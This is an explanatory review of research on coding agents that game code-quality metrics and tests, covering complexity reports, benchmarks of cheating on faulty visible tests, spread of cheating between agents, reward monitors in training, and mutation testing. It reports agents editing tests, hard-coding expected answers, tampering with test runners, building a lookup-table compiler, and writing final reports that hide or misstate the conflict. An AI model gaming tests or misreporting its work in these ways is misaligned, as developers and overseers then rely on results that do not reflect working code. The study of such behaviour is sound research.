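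Agents that received only the complexity report edited 54% to 88% of the listed functions again on Commit0 and 87% to 94% on SlopCodeBench, depending on the model. By the end, 46% to 94% of the listed functions on Commit0 and 94% to 97% on SlopCodeBench met the complexity limit of 6. When agents received only the reminder, 1% to 18% of the functions that had been over the limit met it by the end.

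### Whether the programs still worked

Chapados and colleagues judged the finished programs with held-out tests. With both reports, the share of tests passed differed from the reminder-only condition by −2.3 to +4.7 percentage points on Commit0, depending on the model, and by −5.8 to 0 points on SlopCodeBench. On SWE-EVO, scored by the share of initially failing tests that the agent fixed, all four differences were slightly positive.

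None of these differences was statistically clear for any single model, but the estimates are imprecise. For Haiku on SlopCodeBench, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 15.9 points to a gain of 4.3.

A joint analysis of the four models suggests that giving agents both the complexity and coverage reports may have slightly lowered their chance of passing tests on SlopCodeBench. The estimated odds of passing a test with both reports were 0.82 times the odds with the reminder alone (95% interval 0.70 to 0.96), which would turn a 75% chance of passing into about 71%. The complexity report on its own showed no sign of such a drop, with an average difference of +0.3 points (−1.2 to +1.8). If the drop is real, it may come from the coverage report or from having to meet two targets at once.

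### Splitting functions or simplifying them

Splitting a function can lower erosion without removing any decisions, so Chapados and colleagues recalculated the index as if the agent had written every function with only one caller inside that caller, which programmers call inlining. In the example above, if only one function calls the new helper, inlining merges the functions with complexities of 6 and 7 into one with a complexity of 12, and the index returns to about 0.86. The researchers also counted the branches (decision points) in each program, a count that splitting doesn't change.

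The table shows how programs written with the complexity report differed from those written with the reminder alone. The erosion figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because this check compared individual pairs of runs.

| Benchmark and model | Change in erosion | Change in erosion after inlining | Change in number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek | −0.134 | −0.023 | +1% |
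| Commit0, GLM | −0.124 | −0.029 | 0% |
| Commit0, Haiku | −0.065 | −0.011 | +4% |
| Commit0, Luna | −0.268 | −0.075 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | −0.424 | −0.044 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM | −0.527 | −0.076 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | −0.043 | −0.029 | −4% |
| SlopCodeBench, Luna | −0.692 | −0.063 | −14% |

On Commit0, 3% to 46% of the reduction remained after inlining when the condition with both reports is included. On SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. Most of the improvement for these three models therefore depends on functions with a single caller. Haiku is an exception on SlopCodeBench, but it had almost no erosion left to remove.

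Inlining is a harsh test because it treats useful and pointless helpers alike. A function called `apply_member_discount` may make a program easier to read even if only one other function calls it. The check also inlines both the helpers that agents wrote under the reminder and those written by the libraries' original authors. The percentages therefore don't show how much of the improvement was cosmetic.

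Some programs probably did become simpler. On SlopCodeBench, the number of branches fell by 14% to 21% for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna across the two conditions with a complexity report. Leaving out features or safety checks would also remove branches, but with the complexity report alone these models passed about as many held-out tests as before, so real simplification is the likelier explanation. But on Commit0, DeepSeek and GLM mostly redistributed the same decisions, and their branch counts changed by no more than about 4%.

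A manual review suggests many of the splits were sensible. Of the 20 largest reductions in DeepSeek's and GLM's runs, 17 divided the code into named concepts that a programmer could test separately. Such splits can improve the code even if the number of decisions stays the same, so they don't fit the definition of metric gaming. But 20 cases chosen for their size may not represent smaller edits or the other two models.

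### When the target is coverage instead

Improving one metric can worsen another. Compared with the reminder, the coverage report alone raised erosion on SlopCodeBench by 0.067 for DeepSeek, 0.056 for GLM and 0.108 for Luna. The increase for Haiku was too small to distinguish from chance. The erosion index left out test code, so long or complicated tests can't explain the rise.

The experiment didn't establish the cause. Work on coverage may have distracted agents from the general advice about structure. Consistent with this, every model revised a smaller share of its overly complex functions when given both reports than when given the complexity report alone. On Commit0, for example, DeepSeek's share fell from 54% to 36%. Even so, adding the complexity report more than cancelled the rise in erosion on SlopCodeBench.

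### What a bare complexity limit might do

Every message in the experiment came with instructions that discouraged gaming. They told agents not to create "arbitrary one-line wrappers", scatter related logic across meaningless helpers, delete required behaviour or weaken tests. They also told agents to put correctness first and not to interrupt their work for unnecessary refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). An agent could leave a function over the limit and still finish the task.

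A quality gate that rejects every function with a complexity above 6 would put agents under more pressure and might give them no such guidance. The sensible splits in the hand review are weak evidence of how agents would behave under that gate. They might still write good helpers, or they might cut functions at arbitrary points, as in the earlier example of `fee_part1` and `fee_part2`.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of measuring the code from the effect of stating a target, because the reminder never mentioned the limit of 6. Chapados and colleagues suggest adding a condition that states the limit without measuring the code. Researchers could also study gaming by enforcing the limit with and without the warning against meaningless helpers, then asking reviewers who don't know which condition the agent was in to judge how it split the functions.

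### Whether simpler code helps the next agent

In practice, lower complexity should make later changes easier. In SlopCodeBench, however, a program's erosion was almost uncorrelated with how many tests the agent passed at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only weakly correlated with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). Line count predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. These are only correlations, and larger programs may belong to harder problems.

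Two studies compare agents' work on agent-written code with their work on human-written code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three tasks from real Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. They solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own changes.

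The disadvantage came mainly from mistakes in the earlier work. In 68% of cases, the agent's own starting code already failed tests from a previous task. When the code passed all those tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents did about as well as when they started from the developers' code. In these cases, less complex code was associated with more successes that occurred only with the agent's own code, but not with fewer failures or less effort. Pan and colleagues tested 24 such associations, so the one with successes could easily be a coincidence.

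Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of selected functions and had agents write them again. The new versions passed the existing tests, but agents succeeded less often at a follow-up task when they started from the agent-written code than from the human originals in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points.

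Differences in cyclomatic complexity didn't predict which version would lead to success. Changes in how the code handled errors or invalid input, such as returning a default value where the original raised an error, were a better predictor. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. Complexity may still matter, because the agents had to keep the original function signatures, which limited how differently they could organise the code.

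Some of the evidence for cleaner code comes from companies that sell tools to measure it. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) had language models refactor 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests. The risk of breaking a program was 15% to 30% lower if it had a good score on CodeHealth, a measure of readability from CodeScene, the company where Borg and Tornhill work. But programs with poor scores may also solve harder problems, which could make them easier to break.

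Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) of SonarSource, which makes the linter SonarQube, ran a more controlled experiment in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* They made a cleaner or messier copy of each of six codebases without changing what the software did. Claude Code attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made no real difference. On the cleaner code it read 7% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

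The saving in tokens did not extend to the 13 tasks that centred on very complex functions. On those tasks, the agent read 1.8% more tokens with the cleaner code and opened 11% more files, because the clean-up had often spread the same logic over more functions. Token use also varied between attempts at the same task, and the highest count in ten attempts was typically about 2.5 times the lowest.

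Two of the tasks suggest when splitting a function helps an agent. In one codebase, the clean-up replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that passed each case to a named helper. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another, the clean-up added helpers around a complicated piece of logic but left the logic unchanged, and the agent read 8% more tokens.

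## When do coding agents cheat on the tests they can see?

When a faulty test makes a task impossible to pass honestly, some coding agents cheat most of the time and others never do. The wording of the instructions strongly affects how often they cheat, and agents also copy cheats they have seen a system accept. On large programs that agents could build honestly, outright cheating is rarer than code that passes the visible tests but fails when someone uses its features together.

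The pass rate on visible tests is the best-studied target for gaming. Tests check what a program does, so researchers can run a second, hidden set to find out whether the program really works.

### Ways to pass without solving the task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to write the delivery-fee function `fee` and supplies a test that wrongly expects 14 for a heavy parcel that should cost 13. The agent could edit the test, which might be a helpful correction but is cheating if the developer has told it to leave the tests alone. Or the agent could hard-code 14 as a special case.

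```python
    if weight == 12 and not express and not member:
        return 14
```

The test now passes, and some customers pay too much.

An agent can also pass good tests with a poor program, without breaking any instruction, if it builds each feature separately.

```python
def fee(weight, express, member):
    if weight > 10:
        return 13
    if express:
        return 10
    if member:
        return 2
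    return 5
```

This version passes any test that uses one option at a time, but it charges 13 instead of 26 for a parcel that is both heavy and express. An agent that edits tests or hard-codes answers is exploiting the measure, whereas building features separately is often closer to honest failure, since the agent may believe the function is finished.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

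*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat when the tests contradict the written task. No correct program can pass these tests, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. The tasks come from two existing benchmarks, one of short contest problems and one of real repositories. A language model altered the tests, either by changing one expected value or by adding a second test with a different expected answer for the same input. The agents had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

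When one value in the tests was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repository tasks but only 2.9% of the contest problems. The size of the code may not explain the difference, because agents also had more tools on the repository tasks. Four other models from 2025 cheated on 39% to 70% of the repository tasks. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 and o3 cheated in several ways, while more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing the tests.

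Ozer and Nti (2026) applied the same idea to newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

| Model | Cheated | Edited the test file | Changed the program to fit the faulty test | Cheated but clearly explained the conflict |
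|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 103 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 65 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 83 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 69 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Only 27 of the 467 cheating attempts involved editing the test file, so protecting that file would have prevented little of it. In *ImpossibleBench*, read-only tests worked better against models that mainly cheated by editing. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which can be solved without cheating.

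A model that resists one kind of cheating may not resist another. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate, at 11%, yet it cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks, for instance by opening a proof that it was supposed to find independently. GPT-6 Sol had an overall rate of 72% but never cheated on the software tasks. Cheating on those tasks meant trying to find an existing fix, so they don't measure gaming of visible tests.

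### What the instructions say

One addition to the instructions eliminated cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment. It began, "If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes priority", and told the agent to leave such a test failing and report the conflict. With it, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. Without it, the five models that cheated did so in 88% of comparable attempts. Ozer and Nti added this condition after their planned analysis, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

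Instructions also mattered in *ImpossibleBench*. On contest problems with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the repository tasks, a strict prompt lowered it only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents stop and ask for human help had a larger effect there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

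Telling agents how their work will be accepted can make them cheat more often. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems from ImpossibleBench and forbade them to bypass the tests. Agents cheated in 30 of 68 attempts when they were told that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when they were not.

It is unclear from these results whether the agents cheated or misunderstood what the developer wanted. Phan and colleagues warn that an agent given an obviously impossible task may treat the assignment as broken and try to repair it. Ozer and Nti's instructions were also ambiguous, because they required the code to pass the tests for acceptance but didn't say whether the specification took priority over the tests.

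But ambiguity doesn't explain why so few agents told the user about the conflict. In 97% of the cheating attempts, two language models that judged the transcripts agreed that the agent had recognised it. Only 30% of the final reports explained the conflict clearly, and 22% implied that the code followed the specification. Kimi K3 cheated as often as Qwen3.7-Plus but usually explained what it had done, which gives the developer a chance to correct the test.

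Whether the agent understood the evaluator's intent makes little difference to someone relying on the test results. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating if it violates that intent, even if the model didn't understand it.

### Repeated failure and the threat of review

Agents may cheat more after they have failed. Among the three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's planned experiment, the cheating rate rose from 68% to 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism. Threatening to shut the model down had no effect. The planned analysis combined both kinds of pressure and was inconclusive after correction for multiple comparisons, so the effect of failure needs confirmation. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on repository tasks with contradictory tests. It also raised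 the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, so agents would complete fewer of those tasks without it.

A notice that a human would review every file change lowered the cheating rate from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3 and from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often with the notice as without it, although the risk of detection came up far more often in their reasoning.

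Asking a model what it would do doesn't reliably show how it will behave. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 workplace dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, but then cheated in 86% of the coding attempts.

### Large programs that pass the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied how often agents game tests that they could pass honestly, which impossible tasks can't show. It used 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or a compiler. For each task, the researchers wrote a reference program that passes every test, which proves that an honest solution exists. These programs range from about 1,500 lines for a parser of JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 for the core of an operating system.

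Agents received a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests per task, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests, 93 per task on average, combine the same features as a real user would. The benchmark's main measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The faulty version of `fee` with separate features would pass all four visible tests that use at most one option and fail all four hidden tests that combine options, so its gap would be 100 percentage points.

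Every model in the study passed nearly all the visible tests on average, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an average gap of 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores, depending on how the surrounding program selected which version of the code to improve next.

The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst-case gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000.

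Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact, which grows much faster than the number of tests for single features. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Most of the small tasks use Python and none of the largest do, so the programming language may explain part of the trend.

A large gap between visible and hidden test scores can come from cheating or from a partly finished program. In one run of the compiler task, OpenAI's Codex stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table, and its "compiler" looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected versions by their visible score, so it picked the lookup table.

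Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database handled each type of query correctly on its own and passed every visible test, but it passed only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share the information they needed. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", AI researchers' usual term for scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. But the visible tests had encouraged real progress on this database, and an agent that found the combinations too hard would produce the same gap.

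A gap between visible and hidden test scores can appear even without any attempt to pass the benchmark's visible tests. Claude had built a separate 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, and its development tests had never checked for this.

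### Giving agents more visible tests

Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they let agents see tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that the extra tests help an agent that could already combine the features but had no reason to try. On the compiler, the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on closely connected code.

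The database result is less precise than it looks because that task has only 11 hidden tests. Each is worth 9 points, so the improvement corresponds to about three tests. The visible tests also changed, and harder visible tests can shrink the gap by lowering the visible score, even if the program is no better. The change in the hidden pass rate would show more clearly whether the extra tests helped.

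### Model capability

The studies seem to disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no clear trend in cybersecurity tests and concluded that training methods substantially influence cheating.

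Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Cheating to pass an impossible test takes skill as well as willingness, so a stronger model is better able to do it. On a hard but possible task, a stronger model has less need for shortcuts.

Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

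### More steps of optimisation

An agent that keeps revising its code to raise a score has more chances to find changes that improve only the score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the SpecBench team, tested three models on 43 tasks in which they spent 100 steps trying to speed up code for graphics chips. The agents could see how fast the code ran by itself, but not whether it sped up the training of a complete AI model, which was the real goal.

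After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. The abstract describes these figures as the percentage of gamed optimisations, which is equivalent if every task with a real gain also had a visible one.

Some of these cases may involve no cheating. If a piece of code takes up 1% of the total running time, doubling its speed saves only half a percent, which random variation could hide, but the study would still count the result as gamed. It also counted code that failed when the researchers put it into the complete program, which could be an ordinary compatibility bug. The figures therefore show that the visible score became a less reliable measure of real progress, but not how often agents deliberately exploited it.

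The researchers also had agents review their own work for signs of gaming, but this did not reliably reduce it. When agents did this after each improvement in the visible score, the rate of gaming fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second set of tasks, where agents designed algorithms.

SpecBench gave a similar picture of longer searches. Additional steps didn't reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups the worst gaps grew.

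### Shortcuts during training

Optimisation also happens during training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a Qwen model's behaviour during reinforcement learning on software tasks, where it earned a reward if its code passed the tests. The developers had already removed some obvious ways to find the answer. The table shows how often the model used various shortcuts and how often those attempts passed. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

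| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code too closely to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the code to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
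| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Most shortcuts were associated with lower pass rates. They may not have worked, or the model may have tried them mainly on tasks it would have failed anyway. Retrieving an existing solution was most clearly linked to success, so rewarding a model for passing tests is most likely to reinforce that behaviour.

The Qwen developers then added a monitor that examined each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious ones. On three benchmarks, they compared models trained with and without the monitor.

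| Average result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A team that looked only at the total would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. But the same monitor decided which passes counted as honest, so a model that had learned to cheat undetected would appear honest. The developers tried to limit this problem by reviewing new attempts during training and updating the monitor. Their examples of suspicious behaviour mostly involve looking up existing fixes, so the result is weaker evidence about hard-coded answers.

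### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work on the same project can read one another's code. Vaid tested whether this spreads cheating, mostly with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, with labels showing which submissions the system had accepted. 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

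The effect of having an accepted cheat in the record varied between models. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated without one and 86% with one, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts in which it saw an accepted cheat.

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it. Both explanations have some support. When the record included a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that approval matters, but 68% is still high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Rejecting a bad change may not be enough if other agents can still read it.

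The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

The influence of seeing an accepted cheat partly carried over to new problems in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% and 32%).

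Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels on any submission. When honest agents stayed silent, the cheating rate on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often one appears in real projects.

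### From visible tests to coverage, lint and complexity

These percentages don't show how often agents game other metrics. An agent can pass an impossible test only by cheating, but it can usually meet a coverage target by writing useful tests, or a complexity limit by reorganising the code sensibly. In the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, most of the largest complexity reductions the researchers examined came from splitting the code sensibly.

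The closest parallel to a faulty test is a quality gate that no honest change can pass. For example, a project might require 100% coverage when its program has an unreachable branch, or ban both warnings and suppressions when its linter raises a false alarm. The agent then has to either report that it can't meet the target or game it. Based on the results from faulty tests, it may help to tell agents that correct code takes priority over the metric and that they may report an unmet target. Researchers could test this by giving agents such a project with and without that instruction and comparing their edits.

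Vaid's results also suggest that an agent may treat the empty tests and unjustified suppressions already in a repository as accepted practice and add more. However, Vaid's experiments covered only faulty tests.

Coverage and lint gates may also be easier to game than visible tests. To hard-code an answer, an agent must know what the test expects, but it can add a bare function call to raise coverage or suppress a lint warning without knowing what the program should do. Hidden tests like those in SpecBench would miss both edits because neither changes the program's behavior.

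## Does mutation testing expose tests that check nothing?

Mutation testing usually exposes tests that check nothing. A test without assertions can detect a planted fault only if the fault makes the program crash or hang, so a suite of such tests tends to get a low mutation score even at 100% coverage. But mutation testing can't show whether the expected values in the tests are right. A test that asserts a wrong answer copied from faulty code can score as well as one that asserts the right answer.

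### How mutation testing works

A mutation tool plants small faults in a program and counts how many of them the tests catch.

1. Run the tests on the unchanged program, where they should all pass.
2. Make a copy with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. This copy is a mutant.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" it. If they all pass, it has survived.
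4. Repeat this for every mutant, then divide the number killed by the total to get the mutation score.

Mutation testing can produce a meaningless perfect score if nobody first checks that the tests pass on the unchanged program. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) describes a run that reported 119 of 119 mutants killed. Two tests already failed on the unchanged program, so the test run failed for every mutant and the tool counted them all as killed.

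The table shows the procedure applied to six mutants of the delivery-fee function `fee`. The first set of tests calls `fee(12, True, True)` and `fee(1, False, False)` without checking the results. The second makes the same calls but asserts that the results are 23 and 5. The third adds `assert fee(10, False, False) == 5`.

| Change to `fee` | Two bare calls | Asserting 23 and 5 | Third test added |
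|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 6 instead of 5 | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Add the surcharge at "10 or above" instead of "above 10" | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| Subtract the surcharge of 8 instead of adding it | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Halve the express price instead of doubling it | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Add the member discount of 3 instead of subtracting it | Survives | Killed | Killed |
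| Return 0 | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| **Mutation score** | **0 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **6 of 6** |

All three sets have 100% line and branch coverage. The bare calls kill no mutants because every mutant still returns a number without crashing. The assertions catch every change except the one at the weight limit, which can only be detected with a parcel weighing exactly 10.

Tests written by language models can show the same gap between coverage and mutation score. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that one set of tests for a small Java problem had 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%. For another problem, in which the program had to recognise valid dates, the tests tended to try day 0 and days well inside the month, so they often missed a mutant that rejected the first of the month.

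### Surviving mutants

A mutant can survive for reasons other than a missing assertion. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system that updates tests, separates mutants on lines that no test runs from those that survive on lines that tests do run. An unexecuted line needs a test that reaches it, while a survivor on an executed line suggests that the assertions are too weak or, as `fee` shows, that the tests lack the right input. *Mind the Gap* (2023) recommends using the difference between coverage and mutation score to find code that tests run but barely check.

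Some mutants survive because they don't change what the program does. *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a function that returns `a` if `a < b` and otherwise returns `b`. Changing `<` to `<=` affects which variable is returned only when the two are equal, so the result is the same. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so the highest possible score may be below 100%. No algorithm can identify all equivalent mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent.

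Tests without assertions can still kill some mutants. For example, if a mutant introduces a division by zero, a test that only calls the function will crash and fail. A suite with a moderate mutation score may therefore contain many tests that check nothing, and finding them requires a record of which test killed which mutant.

The main practical obstacle is computing time. If a suite takes one minute and the program has 1,000 mutants, running the whole suite on each one takes almost 17 hours. Tools can save time by stopping at the first failed test, running only the tests that reach the changed line, or testing a random sample of mutants. Even so, Kiele and colleagues note that calculating a mutation score for all of Google's two billion lines of code is generally infeasible.

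### Wrong expected values

Suppose that, under the shop's rules, the member discount comes off before the express price doubles. The first call should then return (5 + 8 − 3) × 2 = 20, but `fee` returns 23. The three tests with assertions still pass and kill all six mutants. Their perfect score shows only that they would detect a change to the program's current behaviour, even though that behaviour is wrong.

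A correct test would assert 20 and fail on the unchanged program. That violates the first step of the procedure, so a mutation tool has to stop or leave the test out. If it leaves the test out, the two remaining tests kill only three of the six mutants, because neither uses a heavy parcel, express delivery or a membership. The suite that found the bug would therefore score lower than the suite that asserts the wrong price, which kills all six.

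Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, consider mutation analysis inapplicable when the code under test is already wrong and the goal is to find the bug. In their example from a widely used Java library, a function was meant to treat two texts as equal if they had the same contents, but a bug made it return "false" when Java stored them as different types. A model wrote a test expecting "true" when given the correct code, but expecting "false" when given the faulty code.

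Mutation testing does expose a related mistake, in which a test uses the program to calculate the expected value.

```python
def test_heavy_parcel():
    assert fee(12, False, False) == fee(1, False, False) + 8
```

If a mutant changes the base price from 5 to 6, both sides of the assertion rise by one and the test still passes. The mutant survives, which shows that the test can't detect a wrong base price. Asserting the fixed value 13 would kill the mutant.

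In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) found tests like this in an air traffic control simulator. One checked the width of the racetrack-shaped path that waiting aircraft fly, but it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function. A mutant with the wrong speed made the path 24% too narrow. The test's tolerance was only 6%, but the expected width shrank by the same amount as the path, so the test passed. When Canedo took the expected values from sources outside the code, such as the published flight procedure, the tests killed 21 of 46 mutants instead of 12. The improvement required no new assertions, but the evidence comes from a single system, which Canedo developed.

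### Do mutants predict real bugs?

Mutation testing assumes that real faults are mostly small deviations from a correct program, and that tests which detect simple faults also detect more complex ones (*Teralizer*, 2025).

Much of the evidence against coverage depends on these assumptions. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew test suites of various sizes from the existing tests of large Java projects and compared their coverage with the mutants they killed. The correlation was moderate to high overall, but only low to moderate among suites of the same size. Larger suites tend to cover more code and catch more faults, which explains part of the original correlation. Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage can help find poorly tested code but shouldn't be a quality target. Since they measured success by mutants killed, their conclusion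 applies to real bugs only if mutants are a good substitute for them.

A study by René Just and colleagues supports that substitution. It used 357 real faults from five open-source applications, according to the summary on the ESEC/FSE conference page *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (2024). Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for coverage. *Mind the Gap* cites the study's finding that common kinds of mutation correspond to 73% of real faults, leaving about a quarter unmatched. But Papadakis and colleagues later found that the correlation between mutation score and real-bug detection can largely disappear when test suites are the same size.

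Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeated both lines of research with tests written by language models. They used 318 Java methods (functions), each with a known bug and a later fix, from 17 open-source projects. Eleven models wrote tests for the faulty and the fixed version of every method. Two of the models were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 13 model settings. The models wrote 101,123 tests in total. A set of tests counted as detecting a bug if at least one test passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one.

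The table shows the correlations for tests that models wrote after seeing the correct code. The researchers calculated coverage and mutation score for each method, then averaged each measure across methods. To study a single model, they repeatedly drew 100 methods at random and compared the averages for each draw. To compare models, they used one average for each of the 13 settings.

| Measures compared | Within one model | Across model settings |
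|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage and mutation score | Mostly below 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Branch coverage and mutation score | Mostly below 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Statement coverage and real bugs detected | Typically below 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Branch coverage and real bugs detected | Typically below 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Mutation score and real bugs detected | Below 0.4 | 0.86 |

A model whose tests kill more mutants on average therefore tends to catch more real bugs. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.83 when the researchers kept three, five or ten tests per method, so it doesn't simply reflect how many tests each model wrote. The number of tests was only weakly related to mutation score and bug detection, unlike in the earlier studies. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen suggest that models wrote more tests for methods with more behaviour to check, whereas the earlier researchers had varied suite sizes artificially.

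When the researchers kept all of a model's tests, the draws differed only in which methods they included. The weak correlations within each model therefore mean that the methods on which a model gets a high mutation score aren't especially likely to be the ones whose bugs it catches. They don't show that strengthening a suite with extra assertions is useless. To test that, researchers would have to compare weaker and stronger tests for the same method.

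Mutation score was no better than branch coverage at predicting which models' tests catch more bugs. But the models were only asked to write unit tests, and coverage may be a much worse predictor when an agent is trying to raise it. When mutants on code the tests never reach were excluded, the mutation score's correlation with catching real bugs was only 0.49, which could be due to chance with 13 data points. Part of the full score's predictive value may therefore come from tests reaching more code, rather than checking results more carefully.

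When models wrote tests from the faulty code, coverage was only weakly related to finding the bug, both within and across models. A test can run a faulty line and still miss the bug if it expects the faulty result. This matters for coding agents because they often write code and its tests in the same session.
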